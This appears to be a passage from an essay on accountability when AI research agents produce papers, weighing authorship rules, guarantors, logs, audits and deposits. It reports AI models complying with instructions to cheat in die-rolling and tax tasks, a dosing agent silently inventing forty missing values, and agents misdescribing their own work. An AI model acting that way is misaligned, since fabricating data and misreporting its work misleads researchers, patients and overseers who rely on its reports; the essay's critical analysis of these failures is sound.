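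In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. They requested only slightly more cheating from machines than from other people in a tax-evasion task, and not significantly more in the die-rolling task. Machines and people differed more in how often they followed the instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die-rolling task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than any other warning did.

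The stakes were a few cents, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current agents. The dial results are more relevant because they depend on what people chose, not on how good the model was. The dosing researcher never asked for false data, so the experiment applies less directly to that case than to operators who suspect what an agent might do and prefer not to ask. A human assistant might refuse such operators or ask them an awkward question.

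### Joint, divided or single responsibility

Nobody seems to have tested different ways of assigning responsibility among a paper's authors when an agent produced it. The arguments and experiments above suggest the following effects.

| Who answers | Many hands | Responsibility gap | Crumple zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every author, for everything | Nobody can pass on the blame, but each may leave the check to others | Closed: the agent's work is covered | Worse for authors who had no control |
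| Each author, for their own part | Better: each part has one owner | Worse: nobody owns the agent's part | Better for authors who had no control |
| One guarantor, for everything | Better: one person knows they must check | Closed: somebody has agreed to answer | Worse if the guarantor can't really check |

Joint responsibility works only if each author faces the full penalty. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, points out that someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, so adding a second wrongdoer doesn't halve the first one's share. Dividing the penalty would also weaken the incentive to check. In the example with five authors, a check saves each of them 50 hours in expected penalties. If a university divided a single penalty among them, the check would save each only 10 hours, which is as long as it takes, so none of them would have a reason to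 do it. But imposing the full penalty on everyone means treating the colleague as harshly as the researcher.

Dividing responsibility works for a human team because the person who did the analysis knows that nobody else will answer for it. When an agent did the analysis, dividing responsibility works only if the operator answers for the agent's part. Even then, mistakes can occur between parts, for example if one author cleans the data correctly and another misunderstands what a column means.

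Naming a guarantor selects the equilibrium in which one particular author checks the paper. But if the other authors then stop looking, the paper is checked only if the guarantor does it. With the numbers above, a guarantor has to check more than 87 per cent of papers to do better than five jointly responsible authors, and more than 96 per cent to do better than two. Guarantors will easily exceed these rates if they are conscientious, but not if they treat the role as a formality.

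Thompson wants an organisation's overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, and admits that the two can conflict. The dosing researcher knows the hospital's records but wants the paper published. A statistician from another department would have less to gain from publication, but would first have to learn how the hospital collected its data. Thompson also thinks it isn't enough to give oversight to people who already have other jobs. A busy professor who agrees to be guarantor for every paper from a laboratory may not have time for the work.

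For a small team using an agent, a guarantor still seems the best of the three arrangements. Joint responsibility spreads accountability too thin, and divided responsibility leaves the analysis with no one to answer for it. A guarantor avoids both problems but must be able to check the work, which gets harder as agents produce more.

### An approver who can't keep up

FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours. To keep pace, one person working 40 hours a week would have had about 36 minutes to check each paper. If a proper check takes 10 hours, checking all of them would take 1,660 hours, or more than 40 weeks of full-time work. An organisation could still have that person sign every paper, which would give editors somebody to blame but make the papers hardly any more reliable.

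A signature gives a person control only if they can find out what is wrong and refuse to submit the paper. An approver who sees only the finished manuscript can refuse, but has no good way to tell whether they should. Elish finds a similar mismatch between responsibility and control in aviation. A US rule has for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. Pilots are also supposed to take over when the automation fails, which is when they have the least time to work out what has happened. The approver of an agent's paper has more time, but also gets involved only after the agent has made all the decisions.

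Matthias considered having an expert verify everything a machine does, and objected that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This objection is too strong for research agents, because checking a study can take much less time than doing it. Spending ten hours checking an analysis still saves most of the time if the analysis would have taken a person three months. But an operator who wants hundreds of papers can't spend ten hours on each, and has to choose between producing fewer papers and signing some without checking them.

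An approver who knowingly agrees to sign more papers than they can read bears some blame, since they could have said no. A junior researcher whose employer gives them 166 papers and a deadline is much less able to refuse. If a paper turns out to be wrong, the journal will see that researcher's name on it and may never learn who set the deadline.

### The developer's choices

Blaming an author also doesn't fix the agent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled while that software was driving. The driver may well have been careless, as Elish's account allows, but punishing the driver would not have re-enabled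 the automatic braking.

The developer of the dosing agent made comparable decisions about whether the agent leaves gaps empty, whether it warns the user when it fills them, and how much it logs. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that interface design matters too, since honesty fell from about 75 to 15 per cent when people set a dial instead of writing rules. The researchers recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do, but authors can't follow that advice on a developer's behalf.

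Penalties for authors could still influence developers indirectly. Researchers who fear a retraction might pay more for an agent that flags missing data, and audits such as Lee and colleagues' help them identify one. But in another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. They faced no penalty for this, so researchers with a reputation to protect may choose honest ones, though an operator who mainly wants positive results and doesn't expect anyone to check them may not.

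If something goes wrong, each side can blame the other. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) describe this pattern with weapons, where manufacturers usually say the user is responsible and commanders may blame the system's limitations or a malfunction. In publishing, the developer doesn't have to make that argument, because a journal's authorship rules apply only to authors. Whether an injured patient can sue the developer is a separate matter. The journal can retract the dosing paper without contacting the developer, and unless somebody else reports the fault, the agent may go on filling gaps in the same way for its next user.

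## Which changes to the rules would close the gaps?

Under the current rules, the dosing agent's developer may never hear about the forty values, and the researcher may escape a misconduct finding because they didn't know what agents do. Researchers have proposed many remedies, most of them in the past two years. A good remedy should make it more likely that somebody finds a flaw, and should give the job of finding it to a person or company able to act on it. It also shouldn't burden honest researchers more than the flaws do.

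### Identifying the agent and its operator

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes giving each AI scientist a permanent identifier, the AI Contributor Identifier. It is modeled on ORCID, a register that has issued over 25 million identifiers to human researchers. A public record would list the agent's model and version, the date of creation, and the ORCID of at least one human operator. That operator would have to log in with their ORCID to register the agent. A journal could store the identifier with the paper, so it would know whom to contact if it later retracted the paper. An early prototype is online.

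The dosing paper already names its operator, so the agent's version would be the more useful part of the record. If someone found that a version fills gaps without flagging them, editors could search the register for other papers produced with that version.

An operator can evade the system by not registering the agent, much as Skuse deleted the notice on the FARS paper. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that journals could use the identifier to reject AI-authored manuscripts automatically, which gives operators a good reason to omit it. The link to a person is also fairly weak. ORCID accepts confirmation by email as well as through an institution, so an operator could register with a throwaway account, and Vidal and Monperrus report that AI identities have already obtained identifiers in other databases meant for human researchers. Operators would also decide when a changed agent needs a new identifier.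 Tomašev and colleagues regard lasting identities for agents as an open problem because agents can be copied, create other agents or modify their own software.

King would give the AI system a citable identity in the list of contributors, with a human guarantor for the paper. This seems a better use of an identifier because operators would risk less by disclosing the agent. Registering takes little time, so it would barely burden honest researchers. But an identifier only helps people trace a flaw after somebody has found it.

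### Giving each risk to whoever controls it

King thinks responsibility for what an AI system does should depend on who controlled the action, who could foresee the risk, who could have prevented the harm and who had a formal duty. King considers it too simple to hold whoever "presses the final button" responsible for everything. Before using an autonomous system, an institution would draw up a responsibility map stating who authorises each kind of experiment, who monitors it and can stop it, who verifies the conclusions, who investigates and reports failures, and who is accountable. For the dosing paper, a map might look like this.

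| Risk | Who controls it | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fills gaps without saying so | Developer | Mark each filled-in value and record how the agent chose it |
| Staff use the agent on patient data without knowing its faults | University | Test the agent, warn staff and restrict its use |
| Invented values reach the paper | Researcher | Compare the agent's dataset with the hospital's records |
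| Someone signs a paper that nobody checked | Colleague | Ask who checked the analysis before signing |
| Hospitals keep using a result after someone questions it | Journal | Ask for the records and warn readers |

This approach gives duties to people who can act on them. It also brings in the developer without making it a co-author, which Cohen Ganot's proposal might do. A university that runs many similar projects could use one map for most of them, so the work involved should be modest.

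A university can't impose duties on a developer by listing them in its own map of responsibilities. It would have to put them in the purchase contract, and developers' standard terms usually place the risk on the customer. A large university might be able to negotiate different terms, but a single laboratory probably couldn't. Independent operators have no institution to draw up a map for them.

King also warns that a sign-off can make a system look accountable when nobody has really reviewed the results. Approvers need enough information, time, authority and competence to step in, so a map that assigned one professor to verify all 166 of FARS's papers would be useless in practice.

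### A named verifier, with records to check

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes that papers list what AI did under standard headings, such as data analysis or literature review, and that standards specify which human is responsible for verifying each contribution. In the dosing case, the paper might have to name the researcher as responsible for checking the data analysis and the colleague for checking the references, so neither could assume that the other had done it.

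But a verifier can easily type their name without checking anything. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites a 2024 NeurIPS experiment in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could game it with made-up justifications. A verifier should therefore have to state what they did, for example that they counted the missing values in the hospital's file and in the agent's dataset. A false statement would then be much easier to expose.

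Verifiers also need records. Mo wants research software to save prompts, outputs and decisions automatically, because nobody can reconstruct thousands of decisions afterwards. King would also record the programs the agent wrote, every transformation of the data, human changes and rejected alternatives, and wants the logs to be tamper-resistant. Agents often misdescribe their own work, so the platform should write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

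Some evidence suggests that such records help. In a 2025 study described by Mo, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah examined two open-source systems that write papers and found faults such as favourable choices of test and overlap between training and test data. These faults were easy to overlook in the finished paper, and detecting them required the logs and code. The forty values are a fault of the same kind.

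Mo acknowledges several drawbacks. Logs take up storage and may contain sensitive data, documentation could burden poorer research groups, and researchers may explore less freely if they fear early scrutiny. Much of the documentation work would disappear if developers turned logging on by default, as Mo asks. Developers are therefore best placed to create the logs, and researchers to keep them.

A rule on logs also has to cover authors who don't have any. Under COPE's guidelines, a paper may receive an expression of concern instead of a retraction because its author kept poor records. A journal could remove this advantage by accepting a paper based on an agent's analysis only if the authors can produce the log, and retracting the paper if they later can't. This seems fair for new papers, since authors would know the condition before they began.

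### Standards set in advance

In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Spector-Bagdady compares three parts of American law. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor's carelessness caused an injury. Researchers who study people can be punished for skipping a required step, such as informed consent, even if nobody gets hurt. The research-misconduct rules mostly apply after the fact, as malpractice law does, but they also excuse people who lacked the necessary intent. Spector-Bagdady would regulate generative AI more like research on people, because a researcher's intent is harder to judge when AI produced the errors.

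A standard for the dosing study might require the researcher to keep the agent's log, count the missing values before and after the analysis, and open every reference. A researcher who skipped these steps would break the standard even if the agent had invented nothing. This would be true regardless of what the researcher knew about agents, so they would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

The standard would also help support a finding of recklessness under the existing federal rules, though less directly. The university would still have to prove fabrication and the researcher's state of mind. But the 2024 revision defines accepted practices as "commonly accepted professional codes or norms" among the researchers and institutions that apply for and receive Public Health Service money, so a widely adopted standard would make it much easier to show that submitting an unchecked paper was a significant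 departure from those norms.

The standard could also help to prove what the researcher knew. In the *Kreipke* ruling, the judge reasoned that Kreipke knew about the disorganised records when he joined the laboratory, so it was reckless to assume that its material was reliable. If the researcher had signed a standard warning that agents invent missing measurements, a university could make much the same argument. Somebody who signed without reading it might still escape a finding of recklessness, but not the separate penalty for breaking the standard. A researcher who did the required checks and missed the problem would be better protected than today, because they could show that they hadn't been indifferent.

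A case from before research agents suggests what such a rule could catch. In 2020, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine published papers on COVID-19 treatments, supposedly based on data from 671 hospitals. The World Health Organization paused clinical trials in response. The lead authors then admitted that they hadn't accessed or reviewed the data, which turned out to be fabricated. If the rules had required them to open the data before submitting, they would have broken the rules regardless of who fabricated it.

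In 1983 Arnold Relman, the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, wrote that asking for data "would probably poison the air" between editors and authors. That worry looks dated now that some journals require authors to share their code. Paperwork is a more serious problem, particularly for people who use AI only to correct their English. The rules on human research allow exemptions and waivers for low-risk studies, and a standard for AI could do the same. It should also avoid long lists of known faults, which will go out of date as agents change. A requirement to compare the results with the original data should last longer.

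### Making careful work affordable

In November 2026, 36 early-career geoscientists published an open letter, *The Human Guarantee* (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). They use the title phrase to mean critical human oversight of scientific claims and accountability for them, whether or not AI helped produce them. They call more for making existing authorship duties effective than for adding new ones. They mainly argue that rules work only if "incentives make responsible behaviour viable and rewarding".

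The signatories worry that if some researchers use AI carelessly to publish more, careful ones may fall behind or feel forced to copy them. The letter therefore asks universities to judge people by the quality of their work and how well they understand it, and to use publication counts only to inform the decision. It also asks that reviewers get working time, recognition and some form of compensation, whether they recommend acceptance or rejection. Authors would state which AI tools they used and how they checked the output, and supply documented data, code and prompts where relevant. Where data are confidential, as in the dosing paper, a checker could get controlled access to them if the law and ethics rules allow.

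The deterrence model supports the argument about incentives. With a one-in-twenty chance of detection, a 10-hour check benefits the operator only if the sanction exceeds 800 hours. If a university counted half of the checking time as part of the job, the operator would spend only 5 hours of their own time, and the threshold would fall to 400. This would encourage checking as much as doubling the penalty would, and it would also benefit honest researchers.

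Somebody has to pay for the time spent checking, but the letter doesn't estimate the cost or say whose budget should cover it. Promotion committees also can't easily tell careful checking from none, though logs and signed statements by verifiers would give them records to examine. Promotion incentives won't reach operators who neither have nor want a university job.

### Limits, audits and deposits

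*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that if researchers produce k times as many papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available to check each paper falls to about 1/k of what it was. A submission cap like STOC's slows this decline. *ReviewCoin* (Welty, 2025) instead proposes that authors earn the right to submit by reviewing. A reviewer would earn one coin for each approved review, and submitting a paper that needs three reviews would require three coins plus a small tax. At that rate, anyone submitting FARS's 166 papers would need at least 498 approved reviews.

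That puts the burden on the people who create the work, but an operator could have an agent write the reviews too. Welty requires a conference officer to approve each review, so the officer would have to tell good reviews from merely plausible ones. Newcomers, who may not yet be qualified to review, would also find it harder to earn coins. Three more reviewers who saw only the manuscript would probably all miss the forty values.

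You and colleagues favour random audits of papers after acceptance, and support this with a model of an author who divides effort between getting the result right and making the paper look good. Looking good pays off only if reviewers don't verify the paper. If q is the chance that they do, the author stops working on accuracy altogether when

(1 − q) × γ ≥ f′(0)

γ is the return on effort put into appearance when nobody verifies the paper, and f′(0) is the return on the first bit of effort put into accuracy. Suppose these are 1 and 0.6. If reviewers can verify 50 of 100 papers, the left side is 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the author still does some work on accuracy. If submissions double and reviewers can still verify only 50, q falls to 0.25 and the left side rises to 0.75, so the author does best by putting all effort into appearance. The model leaves out authors who care about being right,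 but it explains why a large rise in submissions could make each author less careful.

On the earlier numbers, auditing one paper in 20 would roughly double the chance of detection, from 0.05 to 0.0975, if an audit always found the flaw. The sanction needed to make checking worthwhile would fall from 800 hours to about 410. If each audit took 10 hours, the average would be half an hour per accepted paper, which seems small. But the light audits that You and colleagues suggest, such as rerunning the code, wouldn't expose the forty values unless the auditor also had the hospital's records. They also want journals to publish the results as addenda, so that audits stay "corrective rather than punitive", but an audit with no consequences for the author would deter much less.

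Auditors could also choose papers deliberately rather than at random. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) proposes a forecasting system to identify the claims that most need checking, and rewards for volunteers who substantiate their findings. Targeted audits should find more flaws per hour, but some audits would still need to be random so that nobody could be sure of avoiding one.

Deposits could give operators with no career or reputation at stake something to lose. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes them for a platform on which people contribute tests of AI models. Contributors would put up collateral and lose it for malicious tests or "systematic deviation from consensus", and the platform would use the forfeited money to reward honest contributors. The consensus rule would work badly for journals, because a paper that contradicts the consensus may be right. A journal could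 instead keep the deposit if the authors couldn't produce their records. It would also need to waive deposits for researchers who can't afford them, but operators with little money could then ask for waivers too.

Tomašev and colleagues imagine a market where an idea earns payment only after a laboratory has validated it. They point out that an automated payment system can't verify that a physical experiment took place. Deposits have the same problem, since somebody still has to find the flaw before anyone loses a deposit.

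### What people have tried

Most of these proposals have not yet been tried, and the ones that journals and conferences have tried are mostly limits, declarations and checks of the text.

| Measure | Where people have tried it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier for the agent | A prototype by Vidal and Monperrus | No evidence yet that it exposes flaws |
| Declaration of what AI did | Agents4Science, which made an AI-involvement checklist mandatory | 142 of 253 complete submissions still had a reference that an automated search couldn't match |
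| Submission limits | STOC, CVPR and arXiv | STOC still received about twice as many papers as the year before |
| Screening of references | ACL | Found more than 100 faulty papers after acceptance |
| Required logs from agents | Engineers use similar tools, but Mo says no major journal requires such records | Untested as a publishing rule |

The Agents4Science result is the most instructive. Bianchi and colleagues describe a second mandatory checklist, on methods and ethics, so these authors had to disclose more than most journals ask, but many of them evidently still didn't check their references. No journal seems to audit agents' papers at random against the original data, or to take a deposit.

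### Would enforcing the current rules be enough?

Some people would enforce the existing rules rather than change them. ICMJE already tells authors to check AI output, and NeurIPS treated invented references as grounds for rejection. Yet *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that more than 50 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers contained such references and that their authors faced no tangible consequences. Authors have little reason to fear new rules if nobody enforces the present ones.

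This is convincing for references, where the evidence is in the paper, but less convincing for data. To enforce ICMJE's duty of accuracy against the dosing researcher, an editor would need the agent's log, and no journal rule clearly required the researcher to keep one. Enforcement also takes work, and *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* notes that most of it falls on peer reviewers, who are already short of time. The existing duties are mostly adequate, but editors need a rule requiring researchers to keep records before they can enforce the important ones.

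### Leaving more of the checking to software

A different objection is that people can't check agents' work fast enough under any rules. The length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Extrapolating from this, Mo suggests that the gap between output and human checking could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years. Task length isn't the same as the number of papers, so these figures are a very loose guide, but it is hard to dispute that the gap will grow. You et al. call keeping AI out of peer review "a strategy for certain defeat".

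Software can already check papers in bulk. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. More than half were in formulas or other mathematics, and the rest were in the text, tables, figures and cross-references. Unlike the forty values, these are all mistakes that a reader could in principle find in the paper itself.

There are good reasons to be cautious about AI reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that they resemble one another far more than human reviewers do, and that authors can raise their scores by having a model rewrite the paper. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that repeated agreement between models isn't independent evidence. Mo sees a regress, because if we can't trust an agent's research without verifying it, we can't trust an AI verifier without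 verifying that too.

These objections are strongest against AI systems that give opinions and weaker against programs that test one specific claim and leave a result anyone can inspect, as proof checkers do in mathematics. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) would divide the work this way. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief with an unlimited, machine-verifiable appendix. Models would check the experimental record, and people would judge whether the research was worth doing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) suggests labelling each claim as machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling or reviewed by a person. If the dosing paper had labelled its recommended dose as reviewed only by agents, the hospital might have waited.

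People would still have to decide what the software should check. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a person states the claims and the conditions for accepting them before the run, then accepts or rejects the verdicts at the end. The paper warns that a claim will appear sound if every tool misreads it in the same way. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that accountable people will still be needed even if AI gets much better at verification, because people and institutions have to take responsibility for the scientific record. That is a good reason for a person to answer for each paper, but it doesn't mean a person has to do every check.

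In the dosing case, the most useful check is a short program that compares the hospital's file with the agent's dataset. It needs no AI and could list all forty values within seconds. The researcher would only have to give it the original file and read the list.
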